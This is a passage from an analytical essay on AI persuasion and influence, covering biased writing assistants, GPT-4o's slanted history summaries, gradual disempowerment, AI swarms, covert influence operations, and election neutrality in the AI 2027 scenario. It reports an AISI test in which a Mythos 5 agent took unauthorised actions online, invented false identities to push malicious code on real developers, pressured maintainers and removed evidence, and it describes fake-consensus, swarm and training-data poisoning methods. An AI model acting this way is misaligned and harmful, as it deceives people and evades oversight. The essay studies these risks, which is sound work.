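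The limit on exposure looks much weaker for an official who uses an AGI as an adviser. A minister who asks for a briefing on the minimum wage has chosen the subject, wants the answer and will read it carefully. If the adviser prepares all her briefings, she will read its view on every issue she has to decide. This is closer to the assigned conversations in the survey experiments than to eight weeks of help with recipes and emails. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that even someone who tried to avoid AI might not escape its influence, because it could also persuade the people around them.

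An adviser of this kind wouldn't need to reach as many people as a mass-market chatbot either. In *AI 2027*, changing two votes on the Oversight Committee would have reversed the decision to keep using Agent-4. An average effect across thousands of strangers is a poor guide to whether an AI could change two particular people's minds, especially if it had months to learn what worried each of them.

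Kalla's participants also had only eight weeks to come to trust a new chatbot. The survey measured attitudes to a policy, but an official who defers to her AI adviser may follow its recommendation without changing her attitude. She might still favour a higher minimum wage in principle and accept the adviser's claim that this is the wrong year for an increase.

The effect on the general public depends largely on whether small effects add up. Suppose Kalla's 0.034 SD is real and people keep using the chatbot in the same way for a year. If nothing fades, the effect would grow to about 0.22 SD, more than half that of the open conversation. If 60% of what remains of each month's effect fades every following month, the total would level off at about 0.04 SD, hardly more than after eight weeks. The actual effect is probably somewhere in between, because the other experiments suggest that persuasion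 fades fast at first and more slowly later. Someone who talked to an AGI for several hours a day would also hear more arguments each month than Kalla's participants did, which would raise both estimates, though later arguments on the same issue would probably persuade less than the first.

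## Chatbots that shift opinions without being asked to

Kalla's stealth chatbot had instructions to change people's minds. Most chatbots have no such instructions, but their answers still stress some points and leave others out. A model has an unprompted slant when its ordinary answers favor one view without any user or operator asking for it. If such a slant changes what people believe, AI could shift public opinion without anyone intending it.

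Two studies published in March 2026 tested parts of this idea. In one, researchers gave people a deliberately biased writing assistant to see whether it could change their opinions without arguing with them. The other compared GPT-4o's default summaries of historical events with Wikipedia's.

### A biased writing assistant

In a Cornell-led study in *Science Advances*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues asked 2,582 people to write short essays on social issues. Some wrote alone, while others had an autocomplete tool. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the tool suggested about 24 words at a time, which people could add by pressing the tab key or ignore by typing on. The researchers had told the AI to favour one side, but the tool looked like ordinary word-processor autocomplete and was not presented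 as persuasive.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who was asked whether the death penalty should be illegal. When the participant typed "In my view", the auto-complete tool suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, some alone and some with the tool, whose output favoured testing. Afterwards, those who had used the tool were more favourable to testing than those who had written alone, by nearly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That is equivalent to about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, close to the 13-point effect of the AI that beat the champion debaters. The comparison is rough because the issues and scales were different, but the shift is large for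 a tool that wasn't openly meant to persuade.

Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without the tool. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift. About 30% of the people with the tool accepted none of its suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. They weren't a random sample, since they chose to ignore the suggestions, but people who disagreed with a suggestion were probably the most likely to reject it, which should have made a shift in this group harder to find.

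The other experiment had a stronger design because the researchers asked its 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks before the writing task. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who wrote with the tool moved towards its side, while those without it didn't move. Much the same team had found a similar effect three years earlier in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), where 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society.

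The researchers don't know why the tool works. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or work out what they think from reading their own essay. The suggestions may also keep one side's arguments in people's minds as they think. This last explanation best fits the people who accepted none of the suggested text, though suggestions they rejected could still have influenced what they wrote.

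The writing assistant probably had more effect than Kalla's chatbot because everyone using it had to write about the chosen issue and gave an opinion immediately afterwards. A biased writing assistant would therefore most influence people who already write about politics, such as students, journalists and legislative staff. Nobody has measured how long the effect lasts.

### Why warnings didn't help

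About three-quarters of the people who used the tool called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but opinions shifted just as much, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

In another experiment, a warning about political bias did make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. This cut the persuasive effect by 28%.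 The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%.

The partisan warning probably worked because it led participants to see ChatGPT as an opponent. Those who saw the warning wrote more and argued back more. Someone accepting or ignoring suggested phrases in their own essay has nobody to argue with, and a general caution about bias doesn't tell them which phrases to distrust. But the partisan warning also made people resist a chatbot instructed to be truthful, and it would be a poor safeguard if it worked equally well against good information.

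Detailed corrections worked well in the conspiracy experiments, but they are harder to use against a slant because there may be no false claim to rebut. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work if they appeared beside each biased suggestion, but her team hasn't tested this. Knowing more about AI may also help, according to research on politically biased chatbots that Petrova (2025) describes in *Just a few chats with a biased AI*.

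### GPT-4o's summaries of history

The biased writing assistant shifted opinions without open persuasion, but researchers had given it its slant. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested a slant that nobody had requested. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

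Each participant read summaries from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote default, deliberately liberal and deliberately conservative versions. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summaries | Average opinion (1–5) | Difference from Wikipedia (SD) |
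|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, told to be liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, told to be conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries made readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did. This effect was about half as large as that of the deliberately liberal summaries. Accurate summaries can shift opinions through what they emphasize. One account of a bus strike might open with drivers whose pay had been frozen for six years, and another with patients who missed hospital appointments. Even if both accounts included both facts, they could leave readers with different sympathies.

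Shu and colleagues trace the slant to the model's training because no one asked for it. They told GPT-4o to write as a historian and teacher, but it showed the same slant under a simpler instruction without that role. GPT-4o also tended to give liberal accounts of many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) explains that a model can pick up ideological leanings from the text it learns from. Developers can also introduce a slant later in training, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two sources.

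The effect is small, and the evidence for it is fairly weak. If the four groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them has a margin of error of about 0.13 SD, so the true effect of the default summaries could be close to zero or around twice the estimate. The default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analysed separately. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis moderately favoured there being no effect. The deliberately liberal summaries did shift opinion in all three groups.

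Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound if people often use chatbots to look up facts. There is some evidence that a person's bias can grow this way. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and working with it increased their bias. But judging faces in a laboratory is very different from forming an opinion about strikes, and the Yale experiment measured opinions only once.

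Wikipedia isn't neutral either. The experiment measured only the difference between two sources, so GPT-4o could be liberal, or Wikipedia could be conservative on these events and GPT-4o closer to the middle. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, which might have shown whether Wikipedia moved its readers too. It therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o pulls people away from a neutral position, though opinions could still shift if millions of people switched from Wikipedia to a chatbot. Karell adds that people can inspect how Wikipedia is edited, whereas the development of chatbots is opaque.

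### Why a shared slant doesn't cancel out

Suppose 100 historians each write a textbook, and each book leans left or right by about 10 points on some scale. If the slants are independent and pupils are spread evenly across the books, the average slant will typically be about 10/√100, or 1 point. If one AI with a 10-point slant writes for everyone, the average stays at 10 points however many copies of the AI are running.

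Real historians aren't independent, because many trained at the same universities and read the same books. If any two writers' slants have a correlation of ρ, the average slant of n writers is typically 10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) points. If ρ is 0.3, the average slant of the 100 historians is typically about 5.5 points, instead of the 1 point expected if they were independent. Replacing them with one AI would still make a large slant more likely, but by much less than if they were independent. The AI could also happen to be fairer than the historians.

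Being able to choose among chatbots helps less if they lean the same way, and *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) found that they mostly do. The study asked eight models from four families to write about 212 political issues, using 1,000 templates taken from real users' requests. Every model had a default stance on at least 70% of the issues, meaning that at least half of its responses took the same position. The models' biases were very similar, and on a subset of 20 issues, all the models' positions were closer to those of Democratic voters than Republican voters.

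GPT-4o-mini had a clear stance on 180 issues, counting neutrality as a stance, and was consistently for or against 111 of them. Röttger and colleagues point out that some slants are desirable, since few people want a chatbot to be neutral about domestic violence. About 25 of the issues concerned crimes or hateful ideologies. Even if GPT-4o-mini took a side on all of those, it also took a side on about 86 others.

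The formula also shows that having several models to choose from helps little when the models are alike. If users were spread across five models whose slants had a correlation of 0.8, the typical average slant would fall only from 10 points to about 9.2, compared with 4.5 if the models were independent. The models in *IssueBench* date from November 2024, and newer ones may differ more, especially if companies compete for users with different politics. But users would have to notice a slant to avoid it, and most people who used the biased writing assistant thought it was balanced.

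Chatbots may also push different users in different directions by agreeing with them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding that sycophantic chatbots endorse users' opinions almost 50% more than other people do. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that liberal and conservative writers moved further apart. If the two sides move apart, the country's average opinion might barely change while its disagreements grow. A shared slant probably matters more when a user asks for facts without revealing an opinion, because the model then has nothing to agree with.

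### Cultural drift without a plan

A fixed slant would move opinion by a limited amount. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could also change how culture develops, so that culture keeps moving away from human interests without any AI planning this. The paper uses "culture" to mean beliefs, values and practices as well as art and media.

One argument is that ideas compete to spread, much as genes do. Until now, every idea has needed people to carry it. Harmful ideas could still spread, but a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and even consume a growing share of culture, an idea could spread because AI systems can easily reproduce it, and survive even if it harmed people. AI could also produce new versions of an idea faster than people learn to resist them.

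Text written by AI also ends up in the training data of later models. Suppose that human writing has no slant, that training adds 1 point of slant to each new model, and that a share *a* of its training text comes from the previous model. The slant then settles at 1/(1 − *a*) points, which is 2 points if half the text comes from AI and 10 points if 90% does. If all of it does, the slant grows by 1 point with every model. Human writing limits the slant, but less so if people write with AI or take their opinions from it.

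Kulveit and colleagues' early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of other companies' models. Although nobody planned it, a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in some of those models. It did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent it, so the example also shows people noticing a problem and responding.

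Writing assistants provide a less dramatic example. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes research in which AI suggestions shifted people's writing towards Western norms, so that Indian authors described Indian festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people may never object to such changes, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge them. That seems too strong, since people often complain about cultural change and can compare the present with old books or other countries. The argument is more plausible for changes that take a generation.

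*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, replies that even if AI produces most culture, people will decide what to consume as long as they have most of the money. It expects that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who are doing well. The essay concludes that the most convincing versions of the argument for gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power, rather than with everyone losing it.

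*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* objects that such replies pass the problem from one part of society to another. People say the state will protect them if they lose economic power, and culture will protect them if the state stops responding to them. The essay at least gives a reason to expect people to stay rich, since they would own the capital and could tax whatever AI systems earned. Its argument about copying successful people is more doubtful for political opinions. Someone addicted to AI-made videos may visibly suffer, but someone whose view of strikes has moved slightly to the left is no poorer or unhappier, so others see no harm to learn from.

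People may resist for other reasons, and their opposition makes an unnoticed drift in one direction less likely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes the problem worse and leaving out opposition and conflict. Some opposition has already begun in the United States, where President Trump issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government and some left-wing organisers have urged people to quit ChatGPT. Such opposition could also lead companies to replace a slant that nobody chose with one that a government prefers.

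## AI agents that used false identities

People who ask a chatbot a question know that a machine wrote the answer, but on a public website an AI can pose as a person, or as several people who seem not to know each other. In July 2026, an AI agent did this during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), while trying to get a software developer to accept harmful code. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps by itself, for example by running programs and using websites.

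That is social engineering, because the agent was trying to get one person to do one thing. But it did so by faking agreement among strangers, and the same method could work on public opinion.

### Invented supporters

AISI was testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agents had to break into a simulated computer network and complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave them access to the real internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

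Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Agents broke the limits in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

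In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a change containing hidden malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The project's maintainers have to approve each change. The agent researched them and created several false identities. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one of these posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code. The agent also sent the maintainers emails pressing them to approve the change.

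Another user of GitHub, where this happened, then warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent removed the evidence, claimed that the harmful part was an accident and arranged more fake endorsements. It timed these to look like independent feedback, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. It also considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

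AISI discovered this on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Until then, nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

### What the agent wanted

The agent was trying to solve the challenge AISI had set. It mistook two unconnected developers for part of the challenge because of coincidental matches in what it found online, and deceiving them looked like a way to make progress. Nobody had told it to deceive people or told it not to. The survey *AI Deception* argued that influence over people is useful for almost any goal, and this case is a small real example.

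The test may have encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without breaking the limits. But AISI found similar behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

It is also unclear whether the agent knew it was lying to real people. In its written reasoning, it judged that GitHub was probably real, but it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. If so, its lies were more like bluffing in a game than fraud. That offers some reassurance about its motives but very little about its safety, since an agent that makes this mistake once could make it again elsewhere.

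The incident is stronger evidence that an agent will try social engineering than that it is good at it. A stranger wasn't fooled by the code, and the endorsements didn't persuade the maintainer. But AISI says that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on people being alert.

### Secret AI accounts on Reddit

It is much harder to check what a stranger on a debate forum says about their own life than to test suspicious code, which developers can run on an isolated computer.

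On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts to measure whether AI could change people's minds. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the total at more than 1,700 comments. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them.

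404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes AI accounts that claimed to be a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. The accounts also tailored their arguments to users' Reddit histories, according to BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors*.

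These identities could persuade people in a way that arguments can't. A reader can look up a statistic about policing but can't check whether a stranger is Black, and might feel cruel asking a survivor for proof. A Black man who criticises Black Lives Matter also seems to be speaking against his own side, so readers may assume he has good reasons. The AI had no side and hadn't lived through anything it described, so its testimony was worthless as evidence, but readers couldn't tell.

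The researchers eventually emailed the forum's moderators and apologised for breaking its rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the moderators told members in late April 2025 and called the experiment "psychological manipulation". The university stood by its approval of the study, though Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the lead researcher received a warning.

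Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. The university then said that it was investigating and that the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Journalists had obtained a draft paper, but its results are a poor basis for claims about how persuasive the accounts were because it was not formally published.

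That is a loss, because the experiment avoided a weakness of most persuasion research, which pays people to read the messages. The forum's members had, however, come to hear opposing arguments, so even good results would have revealed little about people who don't seek them out.

The experiment showed that AI accounts can operate for months on a well-moderated forum without being exposed, since the moderators learned of them from the researchers. But this was not a hard test for the accounts, because they posted only about 14 comments a day between them and people had reviewed each one.

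### What many personas can do that one cannot

The Zurich accounts seem to have argued separately, whereas the agent in AISI's test used its identities to support each other. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues consider what would happen if thousands of AI personas supported each other in this way. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, and adapt to people's responses. The agents also need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

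AISI's agent did some of this on a tiny scale, using several identities to pursue one goal and changing its story when challenged. The Zurich accounts don't fit the definition because people reviewed their posts.

A swarm's main advantage is that it can fake agreement in front of a whole population, as the AI did on a smaller scale to turn a politician against a longtime adviser. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they decide independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a swarm adds 20 fake accounts that always vote for the wrong answer, the majority of all 121 votes will be right only about 51% of the time, even though five-sixths of the voters are real and each real voter still has a 60% chance of being right.

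The damage could grow if the real people can see the votes. Some will move towards what looks like the majority view and repeat it to their friends, so their opinions will no longer be independent either. Schroeder and colleagues warn that a swarm could also spread one message through communities that normally disagree, making it appear to have support on all sides.

Older networks of automated accounts faked agreement too, but they tended to post the same text at the same time. A language model can give each persona its own style, interests and posting hours, which makes the accounts harder to link to one another. It can also try many versions of a message and keep the ones that get the best response.

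A swarm can also silence people without changing anyone's opinion, by wearing them down with hostile messages. If a journalist needs ten minutes to deal with each message, 30 messages take five hours, while an AI can write them in seconds. Schroeder and colleagues expect that some targets would withdraw from public life before anyone established that the anger was artificial.

Persistence could help with social engineering as well. If each attempt to fool a maintainer had an independent 2% chance of success, 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A single maintainer would probably become more suspicious after the first few attempts, which would lower the odds. But an attacker could switch to a new identity without the old one's bad reputation, or approach 50 different maintainers instead.

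People might respond to fake crowds by ignoring strangers online. That would protect them, but also make it easier to dismiss real protests as fake and to accuse real people of being bots. Schroeder and colleagues think some operators of fake crowds might welcome being caught, because being exposed also makes people distrust strangers online.

### How few people most campaigns reached

The swarm described in the *Science* article is mostly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder and Badji, 2026) finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. The operations that AI companies have exposed mostly involve people using AI to help write posts, run fake accounts or do office work.

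Influence operations had trouble finding an audience before AI, too. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale to rate the operations it finds. The scale runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. The table gives five of OpenAI's ratings.

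| Operation | Main method | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked | Posts on X | 1 |
| Nine-emdash Line, from China | Posts and comments on several platforms | 2 |
| International Burke Institute, promoted from Russia | A supposed research institute advertised on social media | Low 3 |
| Bogus Bylines, from Iran | Articles by invented journalists in real publications | 4 |
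| Dark Clark, from Russia | A false think tank with real employees, and other deceptions | 5 |

The two lowest-rated operations got little or no response. OpenAI found that the only replies to Nine-emdash Line's posts often came from its own accounts, so almost nobody saw the agreement it had faked. The campaign about leaked data drew no support from genuine accounts with large followings, according to OpenAI.

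The Burke Institute had a more elaborate disguise, with a website that listed famous scholars such as Noam Chomsky and published an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of the 36 institute articles it examined were copies of other people's work. Posts promoting the institute typically got few views, although some related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

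OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes the two highest-rated operations. The Bogus Bylines operation used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized publications. The same operators also wrote batches of social media comments, but Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that these got little engagement. The articles did better because they reached the publications' existing readers and benefited from the publications' reputations.

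Dark Clark's operators ran a think tank whose Latin American employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The operators also claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. At least one event took place, and after a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

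According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors and even asked it to find events they could falsely take credit for. AI therefore did little of the persuading in this case, and the operation got its high rating mostly through conventional deception.

In another Russian operation, the operators had ChatGPT write seven posts from one prompt, then published them from six accounts. The most-viewed post got over 150,000 views and the least-viewed got 57, according to Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign*. The largest account had more than 600,000 followers and the smallest had 827. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the popularity of the accounts probably mattered more than the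 use of AI.

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the monitoring company Cyabra studied 274,000 posts about six races and estimated that one in nine came from fake or coordinated accounts, UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* reports. But real users received 99.8% of the views on X. If fake accounts wrote one in nine posts there too, the average fake post got about a sixtieth as many views as a real one. Cyabra said that people, rather than AI, ran some of the accounts, and it found no evidence that the accounts had changed any votes.

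View counts may understate the influence of fake accounts on candidates. In Georgia, fake accounts wrote a quarter of the replies to posts by the candidates for governor. A candidate who reads the replies to learn what voters think could get a false impression, even if few voters see the fake ones.

OpenAI's ratings are also limited evidence. The company sees only operations that use its products, and it may miss the most careful of these. An operator can avoid those products by using a freely downloadable model. The scale measures how far material spreads, so even a rating of 5 doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind.

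### Ways around the audience problem

Propagandists can reach people through chatbots without attracting readers to their own websites. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit. They think the articles are mainly meant to be collected by software that gathers text for training AI models. If the articles enter the training data, a chatbot could later repeat their claims to someone who has never heard of Pravda. The design of the websites is good evidence that this is the network's aim, but it doesn't show how often the method works.

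A more capable AI could also do the slow work that Dark Clark needed people for. It could pose as a fictitious journalist and spend two years writing accurate articles and getting to know editors before slanting an important story. It could do this under hundreds of names at once. But each persona would need a convincing past, and an editor who asked to meet one in person might expose the rest.

OpenAI caught Dark Clark partly because the people running it used ChatGPT to write about their work. An AI company that ran such personas itself would have no outside supplier to report it, and neither would a misaligned AI that had gained control of the computers it ran on.

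## Whether refusing to influence an election is neutral

The people behind Dark Clark set out to influence the public, but people who control a very persuasive AI may influence an election even if they want to keep the AI out of politics. If the AI is good enough to decide the election, refusing every campaign that asks for help may decide it too.

*AI 2027* describes such a case in its "slowdown ending", the more hopeful of its two endings. OpenBrain spends a few months rebuilding its AI so that people can read its reasoning. Unlike Agent-5, the new models do what their developers intend, so the question becomes how the people in charge will use them. By February 2028 the latest model, Safer-3, could run mass influence campaigns better than the CIA if it had a government's resources.

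### The 2028 election in the slowdown ending

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the presidential primaries are under way in March and most of the public wants AI development to stop. The AI system Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, but the members of the Oversight Committee support different candidates, and an earlier monitoring agreement prevents any of them from secretly getting campaign advice from it.

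Some members argue that the government should be able to ask Safer-3 which policies people want, since the answer would help the public as well as the government's chances of re-election. Others reply that the same argument applies to the rival candidates. The committee eventually gives both major parties the same access. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this partly to idealism and partly to the risk that a member would blow the whistle, because Congress, the courts and the public would not accept a committee that chose the next president.

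The Vice President, the governing party's candidate, is trailing badly. Over the summer the government publishes more information about AI, slows its arms build-up and makes peace with China. By September he is five points ahead. Both candidates can have the AI write their speeches, and the opposition candidate can get the same advice the President gets on handling a crisis. In November the Vice President wins easily.

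Equal access probably didn't help the two candidates equally. If Safer-3 recommends a popular policy, the President can carry it out, while the opposition candidate can only promise to. The rule also covers only the two major parties, so an independent candidate gets no access.

The committee's rule doesn't cover the chatbots that voters use, either. In May, a smaller version of the next model, Safer-4, is released to the public with secret instructions to improve public feeling about AI. The Vice President belongs to the administration that pushed AI forward, so voters who come to dislike AI less have one less reason to vote against him. The scenario includes no estimate of how many votes this changed, and the peace treaty may have mattered far more. But a committee that cared about a fair election should have worried about the chatbot as well as the speechwriting. Kokotajlo and colleagues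 say in an appendix that they don't endorse many of the actions in this ending.

### How a refusal can preserve a lead

Suppose voters are evenly split before the campaign starts. The incumbents' human staff can improve their party's margin by 2 points, and the challengers' staff can improve theirs by 5. Without AI, the challengers win by 3 points, or 51.5% to 48.5%. A committee controls an AI that can improve any party's margin by 10 points if the party uses it in place of its staff.

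| Committee's decision | Incumbents' campaign is worth | Challengers' campaign is worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both parties | 2 points | 5 points | Challengers win by 3 |
| Give both parties access | 10 points | 10 points | Tie |
| Give only the incumbents access | 10 points | 5 points | Incumbents win by 5 |
| Give only the challengers access | 2 points | 10 points | Challengers win by 8 |

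Refusing both parties and giving both access are neutral in different senses. Refusal leaves the result as it would have been without the AI, while equal access gives both parties the same tools. The challengers will prefer refusal because it protects the advantage they get from better staff, and the incumbents will prefer equal access.

The tie depends on the AI replacing human staff. If it instead added 10 points to whatever the staff achieved, equal access would leave the challengers 3 points ahead. If skilled staff also got more out of the AI, the lead would grow. The committee might not know in advance which would happen.

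A gap of 3 points between human persuaders is realistic, at least in conversation. In the contest with the AI, the champion debaters did 3.6 points better than ordinary laypeople. If only the laypeople had been able to use the AI, they would have been more persuasive than the debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a version of the paper on that contest, adds that 48% of people initially opposed to a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. But these changes of opinion were measured minutes after a conversation, and a campaign adviser's effect on votes could be much smaller.

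### Consequences, steering and responsibility

The claim that refusing isn't neutral means that an agent affects an outcome by abstaining if it could have done something that would have led to a different outcome. If it can also foresee the difference, it knows that it is choosing between outcomes.

Many ordinary decisions also affect elections. Someone who stays at home instead of canvassing for a party may lose it a vote or two. The committee's position is unusual because its decision could shift the vote by more than the winning margin, and it knows which party will benefit. If AI campaign advice shifted the vote by only a tenth of a percentage point, refusing to provide it would rarely change who wins.

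Whether a refusal counts as steering depends on why the committee refuses, not on whether the refusal has consequences. Its members are steering the election if they refuse both parties because they want the challengers to win, but not if they refuse because they turn down all campaign work, even though the challengers win either way. The test is whether they would still have refused if the incumbents had been the ones with better staff.

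Even if the committee didn't steer the result, it may still be responsible for it. Suppose a council doesn't clear the snow on election day, knowing that most of the blocked roads lead to villages that support one party. It may only have wanted to save money, but the villagers could still fairly blame the council, because it knew what would happen and could easily have prevented it.

How much blame the committee deserves depends partly on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, think it is no worse, and almost all their critics disagree. Consequentialists have to accept that failing to prevent children's deaths from malnutrition and measles is as bad as causing them. Those who disagree may have to accept that the committee is allowed to leave a 3-point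 lead in place, even though it would be wrong to create one.

Philosophers also disagree about what distinguishes doing from allowing. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (Woollard 2024) discusses several accounts, including Philippa Foot's, on which the distinction depends on whether the agent started a harmful sequence of events or let an existing one continue. On that account, a committee that refuses to help either party only allows the challengers to win, since the challengers' staff built the lead without the committee's help.

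Woollard also discusses Jeff McMahan's account of removing barriers to harm, which matters when the committee takes something away. If the committee lends the AI to both parties and then ends the loan, it is withdrawing its own help, which looks more like allowing harm, but if it shuts down an AI that one party built with its own money, it is interfering with that party. A committee that also prevents everyone else from building a comparable AI can't claim to be merely staying out of the election.

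The complaint that a small committee decided something that belonged to the voters applies as much to a deliberate refusal to influence an election as to a deliberate intervention. This complaint is stronger than one about harm to the losing party, because losing an election isn't a harm in the way that an injury is, and one party's loss is the other's gain.

### Can a perfect predictor avoid manipulating people?

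Some people argue that an AI good enough at predicting people can't avoid manipulating them. Suppose a voter asks an AI to compare two candidates' tax plans. The AI can predict that she will vote for Adams if it answers with a table, vote for Baker if it gives the same true facts in paragraphs, and stay at home if it declines to answer. Since it can predict what she will do in each case, it seems to make her choice for her whichever way it responds.

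The argument is right that the AI can't avoid influencing her, but foreseeing an effect is different from aiming at it. A football referee may know that a correct offside decision will lose a team the championship. He hasn't fixed the match if he gives it because the player was offside, but he has acted corruptly if he gives it because he has bet on the other team, even though the decision was correct.

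This difference in motive also changes the results. Suppose the AI has ten honest ways to word each answer. Some move voters towards Adams and others towards Baker, with an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. If the AI picks a wording at random for each voter, the effects will almost cancel out across a million voters. If it always picks the wording that most favours Adams, it will move the average voter about 1.5 points towards him without lying. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a similar selection method to make chatbots more persuasive.

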